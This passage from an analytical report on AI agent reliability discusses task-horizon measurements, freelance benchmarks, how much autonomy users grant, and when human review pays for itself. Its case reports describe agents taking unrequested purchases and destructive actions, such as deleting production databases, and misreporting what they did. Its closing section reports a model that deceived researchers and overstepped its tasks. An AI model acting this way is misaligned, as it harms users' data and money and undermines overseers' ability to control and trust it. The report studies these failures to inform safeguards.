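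For the same models, the converted estimate is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The forecasting scenario *AI 2027* is further off, with ratios of 111 and 114. Naam also estimates that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and nine minutes respectively.

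The 12-minute figure agrees with the rough calculation above, which gave 10 to 16 minutes. Google's account of its own research also fits a modest view of agents' autonomy. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says that humans remain involved even though agents are automating some components.

#### Whether the conversion exaggerates the gap

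METR's direct measurements suggest that the converted estimates are too high. Kinniment and colleagues reported a 27-hour horizon for 50% success, and the matching 80% horizon is probably 4.5 to 7 hours. Naam's 26.7 hours is therefore about four to six times too long for an 80% horizon, and the ratios of 133 and 177 are too high by a similar factor.

The ratio of 33 holds up much better. If OpenAI's internal horizon is 12 minutes, this ratio implies that its models have an 80% horizon of about 6.6 hours on METR's tasks, near the top of the range from METR's own results. Using that range directly would give a ratio of 22 to 35, so replacing the converted estimate with a measured one preserves most of Naam's main result.

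In an addendum, Naam considers the objections that the ECI might not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. A lead by Anthropic couldn't explain the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's models with OpenAI's own work, but it could explain some of the larger gap between OpenAI's work and the best models anywhere. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, and that it made METR redact the most compelling evidence from an outside assessment of Anthropic's research.

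#### Whose hours are they?

The two horizons may also be based on different measures of human time, which is a more basic problem. METR usually times skilled people who are new to the code. Someone estimating how long a task would take at OpenAI might picture a researcher who knows the project well. In the small test by Kwa and colleagues, outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders.

Adjusting METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours by those ratios gives a range that includes OpenAI's figure of about 2.2 hours, so the benchmark and the internal records may not disagree at that success rate. At 80% success, the same adjustment would reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to a factor of between about two and seven. This correction could be too large, because the test was small and it isn't clear how closely OpenAI's time estimates match the speed of its own staff. But a forecaster who ignores it could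 mistake a difference in how the two sources measure task length for a difference in what agents can do.

#### Impossible tasks and interventions

People have completed nearly all of METR's tasks, but researchers at work sometimes ask for things nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a bug in somebody else's system. If a fifth of OpenAI's delegated tasks were like this, even a perfect agent couldn't score above 80%, and any 80% horizon would be meaningless.

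Suppose a fifth of the tasks in each group were impossible. Agents would have succeeded at about 58% of the possible two-to-four-hour tasks and 44% of the possible four-to-eight-hour tasks. Fitting the same curves to these rates gives an 80% horizon of 35 to 44 minutes instead of 10 to 16, and shrinks the gap from a factor of 33 to about ten. The share of impossible tasks is unknown, but it doesn't need to be very large to change the 80% horizon a lot.

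An intervention also doesn't prove that the agent would have failed. A researcher might add a new request, answer a question that the agent was right to ask, or change course after seeing an early result. The records don't show what would have happened without the interventions. The agents' true success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks would be about 35% if all the interventions were necessary, but it could have been closer to 70% if none were.

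These points suggest that Naam's gap is too large, but the choice of tasks probably biases it in the opposite direction. Researchers are unlikely to delegate many tasks that they expect an agent to fail, so the agents would probably do worse on a random sample of research work. Naam similarly says that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can grade them.

#### Whether the gap is growing

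According to Naam, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. The rates that OpenAI published for March and October give mixed results. At 50% success, the fitted horizon doubled every 3.6 to 5.0 months, close to METR's pace. At 80%, it doubled every four months or slightly more under the Weibull curve, but only about every 19 months under the logistic curve.

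The slow growth at 80% therefore depends heavily on the curve's shape for tasks of a few minutes, for which neither group has data. If the logistic curve is right, agents are improving quickly at long tasks while barely becoming more dependable on short ones, which would make Naam's finding important. But a constant share of impossible or badly specified tasks would produce a similar pattern without any weakness in the agents.

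A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which the internal 80% horizon would take almost two years to close at the faster rate and nearly eight years at the slower one. The 50% horizon is easier to forecast because its unadjusted gap is about 12-fold and would take 13 to 18 months to close.

Naam is right that people shouldn't read METR's chart as a record of what agents do unaided at work. His stronger claim, that the chart is wrong about capability by a factor of 33, holds only if OpenAI's tasks are as feasible as METR's and its hours mean the same thing as METR's. OpenAI could test both conditions by having its researchers attempt a random sample of the tasks its agents failed and timing how long they take.

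### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, works without help, and passes only if human reviewers judge its result at least as good as the professional's.

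In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

A project usually has many parts, and the chances of success on each part multiply. This makes long projects hard, but it also explains how success on them can rise so fast. Suppose each project had 20 parts that all had to be good enough, with equal and independent chances. A project success rate of 2.5% would then correspond to 83% per part, and a rate of 41.3% to nearly 96% per part. A benchmark of single parts would have risen by about 13 percentage points, while the share of finished projects rose more than sixteenfold.

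The average on single parts can exaggerate what agents can do now and hide how quickly they will be able to do more. A forecaster in 2025 who concluded from the 83% that agents could do most freelance projects would have been far too optimistic, while one who saw only the 2.5% and assumed slow, steady improvement would have been far too pessimistic about what agents could do a year later.

The index also complicates Naam's contrast between benchmarks and the real world. Fable 5.2 passed 41% of projects with a median length of 11.5 hours, while OpenAI's agents, working without help, finished 35% of tasks half that long. Fable 5.2 is newer than most of the models behind OpenAI's figures, and the freelance projects come with a complete brief. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require talking to the client or working in a team, the kinds of work CoworkerBench tests. Real work may be much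 easier for agents when someone has already decided exactly what is wanted.

An agent with a 41% pass rate would still provide a poor unattended service, because nearly six in ten clients would get work below professional standard. But many of these clients could judge a drawing or an animation by looking at it. An agency could have an agent attempt every project, then review the results, accept the good ones and give the other projects to people. Whether that saves money depends on how long the reviews take, as with AI chains, and on how often flaws surface only after delivery.

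### How much autonomy people grant

Surveys and usage records show what people actually let agents do, as opposed to what success rates suggest agents might be trusted with. In most reported deployments, people let agents do a short stretch of work.

Melissa Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams about agents in everyday use. They found that 68% of these agents run for at most ten steps before a person has to step in. Most teams used simple, controllable designs, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Practitioners named reliability as their biggest challenge, particularly ensuring that an agent's output is correct and measuring whether it is.

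A limit of ten steps makes sense if steps often fail without anyone noticing, because the chance of a flawless run falls with every step. But the survey doesn't show that this is why the limits are so low. Some jobs end after a few steps, and some teams would want a person to approve the result however good the agent was. The answers also describe agents built on models from 2025 or earlier.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, used logs to measure how long Claude Code worked without interruption. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

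The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic took this as a sign that better models weren't the only cause. Users may also have grown more trusting, taken on more ambitious projects or given clearer instructions. The figure then fell slightly. Anthropic suggested that this might have been due to an influx of new users and a return from holiday projects to more tightly defined office work. Neither would have changed how much autonomy the agent could be trusted with.

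New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every action to watching for trouble. Approvals alone would therefore suggest that experienced users trust the agent more, while interruptions alone would suggest the opposite.

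Claude Code also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as people interrupted it. In a record like OpenAI's, a person's answer might count as an intervention, even though an agent that asks before making a risky choice deserves more trust than one that guesses.

Newer data show people delegating much more. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026, over 70% of Codex users gave it a task that would take a person more than an hour. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that each week, more than 10% of users ran three or more Codex agents at once. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of the year.

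The share of users who request at least one task longer than eight hours can grow even if the typical request doesn't change. Suppose one request in 1,000 is for a task that long. A user who makes 20 requests has a 2% chance of including at least one, and a user who makes 200 has an 18% chance. A tenfold increase in use would therefore raise the share ninefold. The records also show what people asked for, which may be very different from what the agents finished or what people accepted without checking.

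OpenAI's researchers now run too many agents to supervise closely. The Rundown AI reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day only watching them could give each hour of agent work about ten and a half minutes. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. At list prices, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day in October, up from just over $600 in mid-August.

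OpenAI notes that spending can also rise because researchers switch to more expensive models or because the models behave differently. Long running times are no more conclusive, since the agent in *ResearchGym* that kept monitoring a stalled training job would have added hours to the total running time without making progress.

### Granted autonomy and deserved autonomy

These records could be evidence of how reliable agents are, since the people who set the limits know their own work and bear some of the consequences of mistakes. But the limits depend on several things besides how often the agent fails. If companies stop most agents after ten steps, ten steps may not be the most the agents can manage.

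The damage a failure does is one of them. In the earlier calculation, the best number of steps between checks ranged from about 20 to one for the same agent, depending on how much damage each failed attempt did. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public programming interface were irreversible, and that a person was involved in some way in 73%. Users who mostly ask for changes they can undo may reasonably give an agent a lot of freedom, but their example would be a bad guide for a company whose agent sends payments.

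How long people leave an agent alone also depends on how easily they can check its work. A programmer with a good set of tests can leave an agent alone for an hour because the tests will show whether the code works. A lawyer might have to reread everything the same agent wrote. In that case, longer unattended runs in programming than in law would reflect the tests more than the agent's skill in either field.

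People may also trust agents too much. Users learn only from the failures they notice, so an agent that hides its mistakes well will seem safer than one that reports them. If an agent fails at 10% of tasks and the user notices four fifths of those failures, the user sees a failure rate of 8%. If a new version fails just as often but its work looks more polished, so that the user notices only a fifth of the failures, the apparent rate falls to 2%. The user will probably grant the agent more autonomy, even though undetected failures have risen from 2% of tasks to 8%.

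Too little trust can persist for just as long. If a company requires approval for every action, it never finds out how the agent would have done without it. Rules, contracts and habits can keep the requirement in place through several generations of models. A ten-step limit that made sense for a 2025 agent would then look like evidence about what a 2026 agent can do.

The length of unattended runs can be a misleading measure of autonomy. If a faster model does in 20 minutes what used to take 40, the longest runs become shorter even though people are delegating the same work. Runs can also become shorter because an agent has learned to ask a question at the right moment. Measuring delegated work by the hours a human would need avoids the problem of speed, but again raises the question of whose hours to count.

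Anthropic reported that among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Because success rose as people stepped in less, this is better evidence that Claude Code can be trusted with more autonomy than longer running times alone would be. Better instructions or different tasks could also explain the change.

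A company could test these explanations with a small experiment. It would choose some low-risk tasks at random, let the agent finish them without intervention, and have someone who hadn't seen the agent's report check the results closely. Comparing these results with those from similar tasks done under normal supervision would show how many interventions had been necessary and how many failures people usually miss. With 100 unattended tasks, a success rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, enough to tell whether the true rate is closer to OpenAI's 35% or to 70%. A hundred tasks would be too few to show that an agent is 99% reliable.

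## Case reports of costly failures and the reliability they demand

Even 99% reliability can be too low for unattended work if one failure does more harm than a hundred successes do good. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how a single action can outweigh a good record. In all three, the agent did something nobody had asked it to do.

### A dozen eggs for $31.43

Operator, an early OpenAI agent, carried out tasks for users in its own web browser. OpenAI intended it to ask the user before any significant or irreversible step, such as a purchase. In *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), the Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery.

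Fowler logged in to grocery delivery services so that Operator could search them, which also let it use the credit cards stored there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order. Fowler replied that Operator could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart. While Fowler was away from the computer, it bought a dozen eggs there for $13.19, plus $18.24 in fees and tip. It reported the purchase only afterwards, and gave the total as $19.68 rather than $31.43. In the same week, Operator had booked a restaurant table and changed a Facebook privacy setting without trouble.

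Operator's safeguard was to ask the user for confirmation, so it worked only when Operator asked. According to the blog thezvi, OpenAI's documentation for Operator gave an error rate of 13% on standard tasks and a serious error rate of 5%, and estimated that confirmations cut both by about 90%. That would leave a serious error in about one task in 200. In a later document, OpenAI reported that the first version had asked for confirmation in 92% of test cases. At that rate, at least one of nine tasks that called for confirmation would more likely than not go ahead without it. The next version asked in 94% of cases overall and in 100% of the financial transactions in the test. A payment page that required Fowler's approval before charging the card would have worked whether or not Operator asked.

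### A database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit and posting about it online. Tom's Hardware reports that he still seemed positive about the agent at the end of the eighth day, despite complaints about unrequested changes and made-up data. On the ninth day, he discovered that it had deleted a live database.

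The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). A code freeze in force at the time should have prevented any change to the live system. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked after some queries came back empty and had run commands without permission. An agent can give a plausible explanation whether or not it is the real one, so the safeguards that Replit added afterwards are better evidence of what went wrong. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development and production databases. Until then, an agent working on a draft of an app could reach the real data, and the freeze seems to have been an instruction that no technical control enforced.

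The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. He tried one anyway and recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the data could have been lost permanently.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, in an incident that the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates to 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes. It ran into a problem with login credentials and, apparently to fix it, deleted a storage volume that held the database.

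In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of how an agent deleted a database the company hosted. The agent found an access token in a file on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one project. In Railway's dashboard, a deletion took effect only after 48 hours and the user could cancel it, but the agent sent its command through Railway's programming interface, which deleted the volume at once. The same command made the backups appear to be gone.

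Farrant's (2026) *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted more than 30 hours. Car rental businesses lost access to customer records and three months of reservations. Two days after the incident, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, confirmed that the data was back. He blamed an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it makes those connections safe. Railway has an obvious interest in how people see the incident, but Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up made it easy to create a token with too much access. Railway now delays deletions through the programming interface by 48 hours as well.

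Other companies may not get all their data back. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, describes a case that summer in which a newer model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a production database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data.

### No denominator

None of these reports gives a rate for such failures. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from a company that sells data security products, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. That would be one failure in about 5,300 tasks if agents had done a million comparable tasks, or one in 5.3 million if they had done a billion. The first rate would rule out unattended work on many company databases, while the second might be better than most human administrators manage.

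The count also depends on what people notice and choose to publish. A deleted database makes news, but a wrong figure in a spreadsheet may never be noticed. The number of incidents can also grow while agents become more reliable. If the failure rate halved while use grew tenfold, there would be five times as many incidents.

Case reports are useful for finding missing safeguards and for estimating how much harm a failure causes. Someone who knows the harm can work out how rare the failure has to be before an agent can work without review.

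### When review pays for itself

Suppose an agent fails at a job with probability p, and a failure that nobody catches costs L. Without review, the expected loss per job is pL. A review costs c and catches a share d of the failures, so the expected cost with review is

c + p(1 − d)L

Autonomy is cheaper when pL is less than this, which simplifies to

p < c / (dL)

If a review costs $20 and catches 80% of failures, and each failure costs $100, letting the agent work without review is cheaper as long as it fails less than 25% of the time. If each failure costs $10,000, that threshold drops to 0.25%.

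An agent with a 95% success rate is therefore good enough to work alone on the first job but not on the second. The $100 job would cost an average of $5 without review and $21 with it. The $10,000 job would cost an average of $500 without review and $120 with it, so the company shouldn't give that job to this agent unless it is worth more than $120. The formula can't be used to rule out both options, because it only compares autonomy with review.

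The formula also assumes that a caught failure causes no loss, which is reasonable when retrying is easy. If a caught failure is hard to repair, review saves less and the limit on p is higher.

#### Rare failures and common ones

Most agents can fail in several ways, with very different costs. Review pays for itself if the losses it prevents across all kinds of failure total more than its cost, c. Suppose an agent makes a $50 mistake in 10% of jobs and a $50,000 mistake in 0.1%. A $20 review that catches 80% of each prevents an average of $4 per job in losses from the smaller mistakes and $40 from the larger ones. The review is worthwhile only because of the larger mistakes, which make up about 1% of all failures. A test of 500 jobs would have a 61% chance of containing none of them.

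This is the clearest way average success can mislead someone about autonomy. An agent that halved its ordinary mistakes would gain five percentage points on a benchmark, but the company would still need to review every job.

#### Changing the cost of failure

A company can often reduce the loss from a failure (L) more easily than its probability (p), and can do so without improving the model. If a 48-hour delay before deletion cuts the loss from $10,000 to $100, the agent can fail a hundred times as often before review is worth its cost.

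Reviewing only the dangerous actions also helps. Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions into twelve classes, mostly by how hard they are to undo. The classes range from reading records to making payments, changing access rights and creating further agents. They consider a fully autonomous agent that can only read to be less risky, judged by its actions alone, than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Suppose a job contains one irreversible action, and a person can check that action for $1 and leave the rest to the agent, instead of reviewing the whole job for $20. If a failure costs $10,000, the check pays for itself as long as the agent gets that action wrong at least once in 8,000 jobs.

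A small check was clearly worthwhile for Operator's egg purchase. If 5% of such purchases went wrong and a confirmation caught 90% of the errors, confirming would take one click and save an average of about $1.40 per $31 order.

The share of failures that review catches can be much lower than a company assumes. Hsu and colleagues warn that people who supervise a competent system tend to start approving everything, and they would classify an agent by how carefully people actually review it, whatever the official policy requires. They suggest measuring this by occasionally slipping in a harmless but wrong proposal and recording whether the reviewer stops it. When d is very low, dropping the review comes out ahead in the formula because the company is paying for review that catches few failures, but dropping it doesn't make the agent any safer.

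### How many test runs it takes

Before a company stops reviewing the job whose failures cost $10,000, it needs evidence that the agent fails less than 0.25% of the time. If the true rate were 0.25%, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.9975^n, which falls below 5% at 1,197 runs. About 1,200 runs without a failure would therefore support the claim at 95% confidence. For low failure rates, the number of runs needed is roughly three divided by the rate.

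| Cost of an uncaught failure | Failure rate below which autonomy is cheaper | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 25% | 11 |
| $1,000 | 2.5% | 119 |
| $10,000 | 0.25% | 1,197 |
| $100,000 | 0.025% | about 12,000 |
| $1 million | 0.0025% | about 120,000 |

Most agent benchmarks are much too small for the last three rows. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, GAIA's public validation set has 165 and CoworkerBench has 100. A perfect score on 500 tasks would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 0.6%, which is low enough to justify dropping a $20 review when failures cost up to about $4,200. Running 60 tasks twenty times each would produce 1,200 results, but an agent like B, which always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others, could pass them all and then fail a sixty-first. So each run has to be a separate example of the job the company wants to hand over.

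The test is also hard to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1%, well under the limit, would have about a 70% chance of failing at least once in 1,197 runs. After one failure, the company would need about 1,900 runs in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim.

A company that only wants to minimise its average costs could accept weaker evidence. If it at first considered every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, its estimate would fall below 0.25% after about 400 successes in a row. But it would run a larger risk of being wrong, and a small firm might not survive many $10,000 mistakes.

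Companies that already review every job can use those reviews to judge whether review is worth its cost, without knowing what share of failures their reviewers catch. If each catch saves $10,000 and each review costs $20, review pays for itself when it catches at least one failure in 500 jobs. About 1,500 reviewed jobs without a catch would be evidence that review costs more than it saves.

At ten jobs a day, that would take five months. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release its successor in October, so the evidence could be several models out of date before it was complete. A company could keep using the old model until the test finished, but it would miss any improvements in the meantime.

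### Targets from aviation and industrial safety

Safety engineers set limits for dangerous failures separately from average performance. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They also cite SIL 4, the strictest level in an international standard for industrial safety systems, and give its limit as a dangerous failure probability of less than one in 100,000. That figure is the strict end of the SIL 4 range, and the standard allows up to one in 10,000 each time a rarely used system has to act.

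Rabanser and colleagues' safety score includes the severity of rule violations. They keep it out of their overall reliability index because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have an excellent average.

Most agents don't need to meet targets this strict. If a review costs $20 and catches 80% of failures, it breaks even at a failure rate of one in 100,000 when each failure costs $2.5 million. At the aviation target of one in a billion, counting each flight hour as one job, it breaks even only when each failure costs $25 billion. A shop that held its refund agent to the aviation target would pay for many unnecessary reviews.

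Testing alone could not show that an agent met the aviation target, because it would take about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft flying continuously. Aviation and nuclear regulators therefore rely heavily on analysis. They model possible failures in advance and require critical software to behave the same way every time. Agents are much harder to analyse this way because their behaviour varies between runs, even with the model's randomness set to zero, and there are no data sheets for their components.

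Engineers also reach very low failure rates by adding backup systems that fail independently. A second copy of the same model is a poor backup because it may well misread an instruction in the same way as the first. A different model or a human reviewer would probably make fewer of the same mistakes, though neither would be completely independent.

The industrial standard may be more useful for the software around an agent than for the agent itself. It sets requirements for protective functions, such as an emergency shutdown when something else in a factory goes wrong. The closest equivalents for an agent are a limited access token and a delay before deletion. Ordinary software can enforce both, and engineers can test it far more thoroughly than they can test a language model. At PocketOS, a 48-hour delay would have protected the database whatever the agent had done.

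### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The decision followed tests of the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people want and permit.

Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the model. People expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. A forecaster looking only at expected capability would have predicted that agents could work with more autonomy from October. OpenAI instead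 withheld the model, so users did not receive any gain in unassisted work it might have brought.

The review formula gives one possible reason deception matters so much, although OpenAI may have had others. Suppose a model fails at 1% of jobs and each uncaught failure costs $10,000. With a $20 review that catches 80% of failures, the expected cost is $40 per job. If the model hides its mistakes and reviewers catch only 40%, the expected cost rises to $80, even though the model's success rate is still 99%. Review then saves only $20 per job compared with full autonomy, which costs $100, and it may be better not to use the model at all.

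GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version that OpenAI did release, had the lowest cheating rate of the models on Gray Swan's tracker. It still did something prohibited in about 18% of its workdays on CoworkerBench, so a company would need to know how much harm such actions would do in its own work before it stopped reviewing what the model does.
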